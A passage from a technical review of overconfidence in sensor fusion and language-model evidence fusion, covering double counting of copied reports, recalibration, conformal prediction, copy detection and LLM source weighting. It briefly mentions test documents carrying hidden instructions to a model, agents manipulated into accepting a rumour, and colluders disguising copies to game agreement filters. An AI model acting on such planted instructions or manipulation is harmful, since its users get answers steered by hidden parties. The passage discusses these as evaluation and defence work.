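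*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match, by a median of 13 percentage points. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so majority voting didn't suffer overall. But a confidence check that works in one mode may fail in the other. For one of the models, a more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off and more likely to be wrong with it on.

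An AI model can often be wrong even when its answers largely agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of the largest model's 50 answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check on newer models, the error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A few of the questions seem to have ambiguous or incorrect official answers, which inflates these rates. Higher agreement went with more correct answers in all twelve of Ding's main comparisons, so agreement can still help people decide which answers to check first.

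### Asking another model

A second model can catch mistakes that the first one repeats. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model and treats an improbable answer as a likely error.

How well a second model can catch the first one's errors depends on how often both make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Adding a second model's activations raised their classifiers' scores on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In one test, however, a large second model scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with the first, so most of the gain there came from using a stronger model.

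Ding's results are less encouraging. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. The two studies are compatible because Tan and colleagues' 9.6% includes questions that the second model got right, and their open questions allow many different wrong answers. An emergency manager who wants a second opinion on a yes-or-no question is in a situation closer to Ding's test.

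If both models read the same ten documents, their agreement does not protect against errors in those documents. The second model might discount copies that the first counted as separate evidence, but their disagreement would not show that this was the reason.

### Removing one source at a time

Removing a source and running the system again shows how much the conclusion depends on that source. *MuninAI* (2026) tried this on a research assistant that answers from a collection of papers. It used 50 questions whose answers each depended on a single paper. When that paper was removed, the assistant declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had previously got right, depending on which language model it used.

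This test fails when reports are copies of one another. In the flood example, the software counted one phone call four times and reached odds of 64, a probability of 0.98. Removing any one of the four reports lowers the odds to 16 and the probability to 0.94, so the conclusion seems to have broad support. Removing all four returns the probability to the prior, 0.20. The test should therefore remove everything from one source at once, which requires a record of where each report came from.

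*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on long documents that state the same fact more than once. When the researchers hid the passage containing the official evidence, between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they also hid every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. Each figure is based on just 25 to 32 questions, but the drop was large in every model.

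Software that searched for copies closed 78% of this gap in the three smaller models. It worked less well for GPT-6.1, where 69% of the answers survived, compared with 53% when the researchers hid all the copies they knew of.

Different passages can also stand in for each other. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed two supporting passages separately and together. For 7 of 51 questions, neither removal alone harmed the answer, but removing both made it wrong.

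An engineer can sometimes find a report attached to the wrong object by removing reports one at a time. If the remaining reports are about the right object, the estimate will shift when the engineer removes the misattached one. This test doesn't reveal an error that the sensors share. If two sensors both read 3 too high, the estimate stays about 3 too high whichever one the engineer removes.

### Planting known errors

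Engineers can also insert an error and check whether the system's stated confidence changes as it should. They can do this without knowing the whole truth about the scene, because they know what they changed.

To test for double counting, testers can replay recorded data and add a second copy of one radar's messages under a new name. The fused covariance should not change. If two independent sensors give a fused variance of 0.5 and the copy lowers it to 0.33, the system has counted the copy as a third independent sensor.

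The effect of repetition on a language model depends on how the information is repeated. When Jain and Vedam repeated a key passage in the prompt, Qwen3 8B was right 58.5% of the time both with and without the repeat, and its confidence hardly became less accurate. A model could pass this test and still be misled by the same report under three outlets' names. Such reprints strongly swayed two of the models that Metales and colleagues tested. Rewording is an even harder test. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim after three rewordings, even when it could answer "unsure". A useful test set therefore needs exact repeats, reprints under new names and rewrites with added details.

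To test for misassociation, engineers can swap the identities of two tracks or replace a report with one about something else. Stated confidence should then fall, or the system should reject the report. When Jain and Vedam replaced the key passage with a related one that didn't support the answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 27%. The average gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) rose from 0.42 to 0.67. For the gap to be that large, its average confidence in wrong answers must have been at least 54%.

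*MedFabric* (2026) tested a simple safeguard on medical questions, half of them paired with the wrong passage. The software answered only if the question and the passage had enough words in common, and 99% of the cases it answered had the right passage. But the test was easy because the wrong passages had almost no distinctive words in common with the questions. Their average similarity score was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right passages. Reports about two people with the same name, or two explosions in one city, would be much harder to tell apart.

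The third kind of planted error is a biased feed. If engineers add an offset to one of several sensors, the sensors should disagree more, and the system should widen its covariance or drop the biased sensor. If they add the same offset to every sensor, the system can respond only if it also uses an outside reference, so this version tests whether such a reference exists and affects the picture.

With language models, the biased feed can be a false answer in the prompt. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched to such an answer gave it an average probability of 0.92. At that probability, ten repeated samples would all be that false answer 43% of the time, so repeated sampling would often show no uncertainty.

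Stated confidence also changes for trivial reasons. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent ways of asking for a confidence score changed the score enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. Testers should therefore measure this normal variation first and count only larger changes as a response to the planted error.

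The table compares how well each test detects the three mechanisms.

| Test | Misassociation | Double counting | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEES and coverage, with known truth | Yes, if the trial includes objects close together | Yes, if the trial includes the real network's relays and loops | Yes, unless the reference shares the error |
| NIS, without known truth | Unreliable, since a wrong match can fit well | Weakly, if new measurements are independent | Only with a sensor that lacks the shared error |
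| Repeated sampling and semantic entropy | Only if the answers vary between matches | No | No |
| Disagreement between models | Only if the models match reports differently | Only if one model discounts the copies | Errors in one model, but not in documents both read |
| Removing one report | Sometimes, if the other reports are right | No, because a copy remains | No |
| Removing all reports from one source | Sometimes, if the other sources are right | Yes, if provenance is available | Only if a remaining source lacks the error |
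| Planted errors | Yes, with realistic lookalikes | Yes, for the kinds of copies planted | Shows whether an outside reference has any effect |

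## Recalibration and prediction sets

Once a test has shown that a fused picture is overconfident, the easiest repair is to correct its confidence levels without changing the fusion software. Engineers usually learn the correction from past cases whose true answers they know, so it works only if new cases go wrong in the same way.

### Inflating a covariance

For a tracker, the simplest correction multiplies every covariance by a fixed number above 1. *Opal.jl* (2026), a software framework for combining models with observations, describes this for filters that represent uncertainty as a set of possible states. The filter multiplies each state's distance from the mean by the same factor. This leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the covariance by the square of the factor, so a factor of 1.5 multiplies the covariance by 2.25.

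The ten sensors with an error correlation of 0.3 had a stated variance of 0.10 and an actual variance of 0.37, so multiplying the stated variance by 3.7 corrects it exactly. But if eight of the sensors fail, the same factor turns a stated 0.50 into 1.85, almost three times the actual 0.65. If the operator instead adds 90 sensors, the factor turns a stated 0.01 into 0.037, but the actual variance is 0.31.

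Some filters therefore adjust the correction as they run. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025) describes a method for testing electronic converters in which the filter inflates its whole covariance whenever a measurement is unexpectedly far from the prediction, so the next few measurements count for more. *CAR-EnKF* (2026) also enlarges a covariance when measurements differ from predictions by more than expected, but it corrects for nonlinear relations between state and measurement. Its correction vanishes when the relation is linear, even though double counting also happens in linear systems. Neither method would react to an error that two sensors share because they use the same misaligned map.

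A learned error model predicts a separate covariance for each moment. In *MUSE*, Kim, Che and colleagues (2026) built one for drones that work out their position from cameras and motion sensors. Their network takes the sensor data and an existing tracker's estimates, and outputs a position correction and a covariance. They trained it on four flights from the public EuRoC dataset and tested it on a fifth in the same hall. For a tracker called MSCKF, the actual error differed from the tracker's error estimate by 90% on average, and from MUSE's estimate by 14%. For ORB-SLAM 3, MUSE did slightly worse than a simple bell curve fitted to the errors (10% against 8%).

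On a harder set of the researchers' own flights, the average gap was about 40%. Adding motion data to the camera and tracker data made position estimates more accurate on these flights but calibration slightly worse. The paper gives no coverage or interval widths, and its measure ignores the direction of the error, so the remaining 40% gap could be overconfidence or excess caution. A network like this can learn that blurred images mean larger errors, but it could learn about repeated data only if the amount of repetition varied in training and was detectable in the input.

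### One temperature for every case

Temperature scaling does for probabilities what inflation does for covariances. It divides the log-odds by a number $T$, the temperature, which gives

$$\text{odds after}=(\text{odds before})^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards one half. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the known outcomes in a separate set of cases most probable. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases and maps stated confidence to the observed share of correct answers. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that neither method changes which class a classifier predicts.

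Recalibration works well when conditions stay the same. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of a standard image classifier from 4.2% to 1.1%.

Copied reports are a harder test. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, the prior is even, and the software counts every copy as a new observer. In the calibration data each source appears exactly twice, so the software states odds of 16, or 0.94, and is right 80% of the time. The best temperature is 2, because the square root of 16 is 4, and odds of 4 are a probability of 0.80. Here is what the same setting does elsewhere:

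| Matching reports | Stated probability | With temperature 2 | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, once | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One source, twice | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One source, five times | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Two independent sources, once each | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

A better curve can't solve this, because one source counted twice and two independent sources both start at 0.94, and any correction that uses only the stated probability must treat them alike. If the 0.94 cases are split evenly between the two kinds, isotonic regression will output 0.87, which is calibrated for the two kinds together but wrong for each. The manager who needs 0.9 to send a convoy would then hold it back even when two independent observers had justified sending it.

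Duplicate reports are harder to correct for when sources disagree. Suppose one source reports "passable" in four copies, while two others each report "impassable" once. The software multiplies the odds by 4 for each "passable" and divides them by 4 for each "impassable", which gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of "passable". Counting each source once gives odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. Temperature scaling cannot turn the first result into the second, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across one half.

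Recalibration can also be unreliable when conditions change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested recalibrated image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures. Recalibration helped with clean or mildly corrupted pictures, but it could make calibration worse when the corruption was severe.

Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones can help under two conditions, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out for language models that act as judges. The old data must include every kind of case that occurs later, and cases of the same kind must still have the same chance of each outcome. If the software records only its stated probability, a change in copying breaks the second condition, because a stated probability of 0.94 may be right 94% of the time one month and 80% the next.

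### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a range of values, or a set of answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. To get 90% intervals for a tracker, an engineer can take 99 past cases that were not used in training and divide the size of each error by its stated standard deviation. The 90th smallest of these ratios is the multiplier $q$. Each new interval extends $q$ stated standard deviations to either side of the estimate.

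The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, meaning that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally probable. The new ratio is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $n$ old cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the engineer uses the ratio with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the stated covariance is wrong or the errors don't follow a bell curve.

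For the ten correlated sensors, if their errors follow a bell curve, $q$ comes out at about 3.2 and the interval extends 1.0 to either side, the same as with the correct covariance. But $q$ is again one number for every case. After the operator adds 90 sensors, the interval extends only 0.32 to either side and contains the truth 43% of the time. With only two sensors left, it contains the truth 99% of the time and is much wider than necessary. In both situations, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the old cases are successive radar scans of one aircraft and the new case is a different aircraft.

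The guarantee also depends on which values are treated as true. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), which fuses sensors without true values to learn from, warns that a wrong model can still show the intended coverage if it is internally consistent. It therefore adds a second check against the sensor readings, after subtracting each sensor's estimated bias. That check would presumably also miss an offset that the model has failed to learn.

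### Calibration by group

A system can look well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in rare cases. Suppose that, of the cases given a probability of 0.94, 95% have two independent sources and 5% have one source counted twice. Overall, 93.4% of the answers are correct, which is less than 1 percentage point below the stated figure. Among the double-counted cases only 80% are correct, and every convoy sent on that basis has an expected loss of 1. Dramatic claims probably get copied more than dull ones, so the double-counted cases may include the ones that matter most.

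Hidden groups can also be large. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined 12 language models on four benchmarks. They trained a network to group questions on which a model's confidence was wrong in the same direction. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the worst group's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that group held 41% of the questions on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse on questions where it had been good.

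If engineers know which groups matter, they can calibrate each one separately. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) did this for every combination of available inputs. The tests had a target coverage of 90% and used handwritten digits paired with recordings of the spoken digit, and two sets of video clips labelled for sentiment or humour.

| Data and threshold | Coverage, all inputs present | Coverage, some missing | Average answers in the set |
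|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one threshold | 89% | 67% | 1.8 of 10 |
| Digits, one per combination | 89% | 89% | 5.7 of 10 |
| Sentiment, one threshold | 88% | 94% | 4.6 of 7 |
| Sentiment, one per combination | 89% | 90% | 4.7 of 7 |
| Humour, one threshold | 90% | 95% | 1.8 of 2 |
| Humour, one per combination | 91% | 90% | 1.7 of 2 |

With digits, the single threshold covered only 74% of all test cases. A threshold from calibration data with the same mix of missing inputs would have covered about 90%, so part of this failure probably comes from a mismatch between the calibration and test data. Even a well-matched single threshold would guarantee only average coverage and could still cover too few of the incomplete cases. Restoring coverage for those cases requires larger prediction sets, and a set of five or six of the ten digits isn't much help to anyone reading a number.

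*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about data from several sites. Calibration on the pooled data is valid only for that mixture of sites, and a single prediction set that covers every site may have to be larger than any one site needs.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) describes a method that, for each new case, picks the source with the most data on similar cases and uses that source's prediction set. On satellite images from five world regions with 62 possible labels, the sets covered the true label in 88.6% of cases, against a target of 90%, and had a median of 7.1 labels. Coverage was lower in Asia and Europe even though the sets there were larger. On American data about the use of medical care, coverage was between 89% and 90%, and the intervals were about 2.9 wide on a logarithmic scale. If those are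 natural logarithms, the top of a typical interval is roughly 18 times the bottom. The method assumes that the same inputs lead to the same spread of outcomes in every source.

When reports are copied, it helps to group cases by the number of reports and the number of sources. If every source appears equally often, the right temperature is the number of reports divided by the number of sources, which is 5 for one source counted five times and 1 for two independent sources. This temperature corrects every row of the copying table.

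Calibrating each group separately requires a lot of data. Moayedikia recommends about 100 calibration cases per group for a stable threshold. With up to five reports, there are 15 possible combinations of reports and sources, which would take some 1,500 cases with known outcomes. Small samples can't distinguish the groups. Even if a stated probability of 0.94 is correct, eight or fewer of ten answers would be right about 11% of the time. The software also needs an accurate count of sources. If it counted a rewritten article as a new source, it would put the case in the wrong group.

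### Confidence after reading several documents

Language models can state their confidence in an answer, but this confidence is often poorly calibrated when the prompt contains several documents. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving them three retrieved passages per question. Averaged over four question sets, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method.

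They then gave two of the models the correct passage together with two others. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, stated confidence hardly changed, although calibration became much worse. When the extra passages were irrelevant, confidence went up. Training on about 2,000 examples reduced the calibration error, but one of the rules behind those examples is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That rule is reasonable for trivia but doesn't help with events after the model's training, such as a bridge that flooded this morning.

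Good evidence can make a large difference to a stronger model. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to scientific claims 48.7% of the time alone and 89.3% of the time with an online search. If the search sometimes turned up the published ratings, the improvement is weaker evidence of how well the model would weigh new reports.

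A newer approach trains models to adjust their confidence to the evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) showed models the same question with different parts of the evidence and counted how often they answered correctly from each part. They then trained each model to predict that success rate before answering. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from three paragraphs, the Brier score fell from 0.182 to 0.092.

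A global rescaling of the original confidence reached 0.123, about two thirds of the improvement. But rescaling couldn't change the order of the cases, so the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one stayed at 0.74. The new training raised it to 0.83. Li and colleagues varied which evidence was present but not how often it was repeated. Adding prompts with one, two and five copies of a report would test whether the method also works for double counting.

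*DualStake* (2026) also suggests judging the evidence first. In small research agents, confidence in the evidence was a better predictor of a correct answer than confidence in the answer itself.

### When the system declines to answer

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is too low, or output a set that contains every possible answer. Whether this helps depends on what the decision maker can do instead. A wrong route would delay the relief convoy by five hours, and sending someone to look first would delay it by one. Looking first is the best choice only if the probability that the bridge is passable is between 0.2 and 0.8.

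If nobody is free to check, the manager still has to choose a route, and a set containing both "passable" and "impassable" gives no reason to prefer either. A manager who picks at random loses 2.5 hours on average. Using a calibrated probability of 0.6 would reduce that to 2 hours, so a system that declines to answer should still report its probability.

Coverage figures can make a system that often declines to choose look more reliable than it is, because a set containing every possible answer always contains the truth. In Moayedikia's humour test, the sets contained an average of 1.72 of the two possible answers. If no sets were empty, 72% of them contained both answers. Total coverage was 90%, so the single-answer sets must have been right only about 65% of the time. A user who sees one answer labelled "90% coverage" would trust it far too much.

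Guarding against unknown dependence between sources can leave many questions undecided. In *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026) simulated five robots that map a building together. For each place, every robot sends its neighbours one number as evidence against "free" and another as evidence against "occupied". The scaling ensures that the number for the true label averages at most 1. The robots average the numbers they receive for each label and reject the label if the result reaches 5.

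A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 5 at most 20% of the time, so the map keeps the true label at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds however strongly the robots' errors are correlated, because correlation doesn't change the mean of an average. But it requires each robot's own scaling to be right. Mahajan and colleagues set the scaling with labelled data from the same later period as the test, which a working robot would not yet have.

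The fused maps' prediction sets included the true label 98% to 99% of the time, far above the 80% target. But when each robot received data from only two others, the maps gave a single label for just 44% of the test points, compared with 85% when all five robots shared data. Those single labels were right about 98% of the time, but only about 5% of the building was occupied, so a map that marked everything free would be right about 95% of the time. Much of the remaining uncertainty was along the edges of obstacles, where a robot most needs to know whether the space is free.

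Coverage is also harder to guarantee when a system waits for more data. *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026) guarantees coverage for the set of possible targets at a given moment, but not for the fallback set that keeps its planner running. A guarantee for each moment also doesn't hold for all moments together. If a system keeps only the targets that appear in all of ten successive 90% sets, and the misses are independent, the true target remains in the set 35% of the time.

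Declining to answer does less harm when the system also shows what is missing. Moayedikia's network reports an uncertainty for each input, so a user can see whether the sound or the picture is the problem. For copied reports, a label such as "five reports, one source" would show the manager the need for a second observer rather than another article.

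## Discounting dependent sources in text

Someone has to know how many sources there are to write a label such as "five reports, one source", and the reports may not show it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two matching reports of equal reliability. For the two observers at the bridge, the correct probability is 0.80 if one copied the other and 0.94 if not. A rule that uses only the two reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. A better language model doesn't help unless the text contains some clue to its origin.

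Similar wording is a poor clue that reports share a source. Bara had a small language model estimate companies' revenue from invented memos, then replaced the explanations with stock phrases but kept the estimates. Software then grouped the reports, four at a time, by how similar their explanations were. Changing the phrasing raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while raising the number of memos behind the reports from one to four raised it by only 0.04. In the cases designed to mislead, every similarity threshold either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo. The phrasing was artificial, so ordinary reports should be easier to sort, but someone who wanted to disguise copies could write this way.

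### Recording where reports come from

The most direct remedy is to store each report's origin when it arrives, along with any earlier reports it draws on. Trial numbers served this purpose for medical papers. When language models write summaries for one another, the record also has to cover what they add. In one test from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed of messages. More than half still accepted a rumour after a majority vote, and a judge that could read the original material did not bring acceptance below half. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent made itself. If a fragment turns out to be wrong, the record shows which conclusions to correct.

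Bara notes that two reports can share an error even if such a record shows that they have separate origins, as when two observers look at the bridge through the same fog. The record may also be false. If a system gives independent reports more weight, anyone who copies has a reason to hide it, and a group can invent several origins for one story. A journalist or an intelligence service that keeps honest records may still have to keep a source secret. Cryptography might let them prove that two reports have different sources without naming either, but Bara treats this as an open problem.

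A language model that paraphrases a report may correct or supplement it using information from its training. The paraphrase then contains evidence that the original did not, and the record would have to list the model as a source.

### Inferring copies from shared mistakes

Where no record exists, software can look for copying in the sources' past answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a method for this in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) and explain it in *Data Fusion* (2015). Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two good sources will often agree because they are both right, but there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

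Let the sources have accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let each question have $n$ possible wrong answers, all equally likely. Independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}$$

If the second source copies a share $c$ of its answers from the first, the probability becomes

$$c(1-A_1)+(1-c)\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}$$

The formulas for a shared correct answer follow the same pattern. Here are the results for two sources that are each right 80% of the time, with five possible wrong answers and a copier that copies 80% of its answers:

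| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.008 | 0.16 | 20 |
| Different answers | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

The software multiplies the ratios for every question both sources answered. Ten shared correct answers make copying only about six times as likely as before, while three shared mistakes make it about 8,000 times as likely.

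Dong and colleagues give an example with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, which is wrong about three, so a simple majority vote also gets three wrong. The first two sources agree on three correct answers, and the method calculates a 0.92 probability that they are independent. The third and fourth share two correct answers and three mistakes. With the same settings and an accuracy of 40% for each, the formulas give a probability of independence below 0.001.

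Next, the method reduces each copier's vote to the share that it probably did not copy. If copying is certain and covers 80% of the answers, three sources in one family have $1+0.2+0.04=1.24$ votes between them. For two of the three researchers, this lets the two correct sources outvote the three wrong ones. For the third researcher, only the first source has the right answer, so the method also has to account for each source's accuracy.

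This requires knowing which answers are wrong, which the vote is meant to determine. The software therefore starts with a guess, then repeatedly estimates which sources copy, recounts the votes, and updates each source's accuracy until the results settle. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a widely copied source wins the first vote, and its mistakes then look like correct answers that many sources happen to share.

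Dong and colleagues tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote found the right authors for 71% of them. Allowing for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying to 83%, and allowing for both to 87%. Popularity was a bad guide to quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

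*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copies of a usually reliable source are hard to detect because they share few mistakes. Undetected copies do little harm until the source makes a mistake, when each copy is counted as confirmation. The survey adds that the analysis is more complicated when sources copy through intermediaries or when several copy the same original. Colluding sources can also disagree on purpose to hide their dependence. With the ratios in the table, changing the answers to two unimportant questions cancels the evidence of copying from one shared mistake.

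When sources make the same mistakes without copying each other, the method still classifies them as copiers. This usefully reduces the weight of their shared errors, but it also reduces the weight of their agreement on matters that each checked separately. If most sources share a mistake, the method may classify it as true.

For an emergency manager, the main obstacle is a lack of data for comparing sources. Of some 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common. Three accounts of this morning's flood offer far less to compare unless their publishers have a long shared history. Yes-or-no questions are also less revealing because only one wrong answer is possible, which lowers the ratio for a shared mistake from 20 to about 4.

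### Agreement beyond chance

Another approach scores each source by its agreement with the others and leaves out those with low scores. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes such a filter for AI search summaries. The filter splits the sources at random into two halves, and a language model summarises each half and breaks the summary into claims. The filter then checks whether each source in the other half supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The claims used to score a source come from other documents, so its author can't choose them.

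The score is a source's rate of agreement with its peers on the same claim, minus its rate of agreement with them on different claims. The subtraction removes agreement that carries no information. A source that contradicts everything agrees with its peers as often on different claims as on the same one, so it scores zero. For two independent sources that take a position on every claim, the expected score is

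$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_1\eta_2$$

where $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true. Each $\eta$ is the probability that a source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If half the claims are true and both sources are right 80% of the time, each $\eta$ is 0.6 and the score is 0.18. Counting directly gives the same result, because the sources agree on 68% of identical claims and 50% of different ones.

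Jiang and colleagues tested the filter on two sets of questions. Each question came with four reliable documents, a short correct one, a deceptive one, and one with hidden instructions to the model. The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 72% on one set and from 16% to 77% on the other. When they instead kept only claims that a majority of sources supported, 38% to 39% of answers were correct. In another test, they added four sources that contradicted every claim, and the filter correctly scored those sources near zero.

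However, the four reliable documents were paraphrases of a single reference answer, so the filter favored several copies of one source and did well because that source was right. The theory assumes that sources err independently once the truth is fixed. Copies break this assumption, and this raises their scores. Two sources that follow the same script always agree on the same claim. If the script supports half the claims, their score is $1-0.5$, or 0.5, even if the script is unrelated to the truth.

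Suppose there are four honest sources, each right 80% of the time, and four others that share such a script. Honest sources agree with the script only by chance, so they average 0.08 over all their peers, while the colluders average 0.21. Both groups pass the filter's threshold of 0.06, but the colluders rank higher. Separate journalists who all believed the same false press release would get a similar advantage. Bara makes the general point that a system that rewards agreement without determining its cause can reward copying.

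### What another report from the same source adds

Keeping only one report from each source can discard useful information when the reports are more than copies. Two analysts who read the same intercepted message may each notice something the other missed. The second analysis is therefore worth something, though less than a new message.

One way to allow for this is to group reports with a common origin and count each group as its effective number of independent sources. Bara shows that this method is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and are all equally large and equally correlated. It needs the reports' origins and a figure for the correlation between their errors. Colluders defeat it by hiding the origins, so the software treats their reports as independent. It also misses errors shared by reports with different origins.

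The revenue memos show why ancestry alone isn't enough. Bara calculated 95% intervals for each company's revenue. With one report per company, the intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from one memo and treated as independent, that fell to 26%. When 16 reports each came from a different memo, the same calculation produced intervals that contained the true revenue 93% of the time, so the shared memo caused the drop.

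Allowing for the shared memo raised coverage to between 85% and 94%. Most of the remaining gap arose because the language model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors on repeated readings. Once Bara also allowed for that, coverage was 94% to 95% for any number of reports. With these figures, 32 readings of one memo are worth only 1.2 independent reports. Bara tested one small model on one kind of invented document, so the numbers won't apply to intelligence reports, but anyone who sends one document to several copies of a model needs to measure the correlation between the copies' errors.

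### Six reports with a known correct answer

Bara's formulas combine reports outside the language model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether the models themselves can weight dependent reports correctly. They generated 2,976 small problems in which a hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the prior probability of a 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each have their own reading of the state and send three reports, and each report may misstate the reading. Each report alone is right 65% of the time.

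Shao and colleagues varied the dependence, which is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. At 1, the three reports always match, so the second and third add no information. At 0, the reports have the same source label but their errors are independent, as if three reporters from one newspaper had each gone to look at the bridge. The study also used values of 0.3 and 0.6. Because the researchers knew exactly how the reports were generated, they could calculate the correct probability for every problem.

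If a source's three reports agree, they should count as 3 independent reports when their dependence is 0, but as only 1.70 when it is 0.3. At 0.3, the second report adds 0.53 and the third adds 0.18. The formula for the effective number of sources gives 1.88, which is close but not exact for yes-or-no reports. If two of the reports say one thing and the third says the opposite, the source should count as exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

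The four commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Opus and Sol ran with a low reasoning setting, while Haiku and Luna ran without a separate reasoning step. The table shows the weight each model placed on a source whose reports all agreed, before receiving any advice on counting.

| | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
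| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Correct probability if all six reports say 1, from an even prior | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Opus and Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but three of their 5,952 answers. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. With pure copies, its weight of 2.91 corresponds to a probability of 0.97, but the correct probability is 0.78. Luna mostly stayed near the prior, and over half of its answers repeated it.

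### Why counting once can make things worse

Calculating the error of a fixed counting rule does not require a model. The next table shows the average squared difference between a rule's probability and the correct one.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count only each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
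| One vote per source, by majority of its reports | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Counting every report is ideal when the reports are independent and works worst when they are copies. Counting each source once, either by majority vote among its reports or by keeping only the earliest, is ideal for copies, but the majority vote is better in every other case. When a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is the minority report a third of the time, and the earliest-report rule then follows it. That rule is also easy to exploit for anyone who can make a false report arrive first.

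Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only each source's earliest original report, count it once and ignore the rest. All six reports stayed in the prompt. Here is each model's error before and after the instruction:

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 → 0.044 | 0 → 0.023 | 0 → 0.012 | 0 → 0 |
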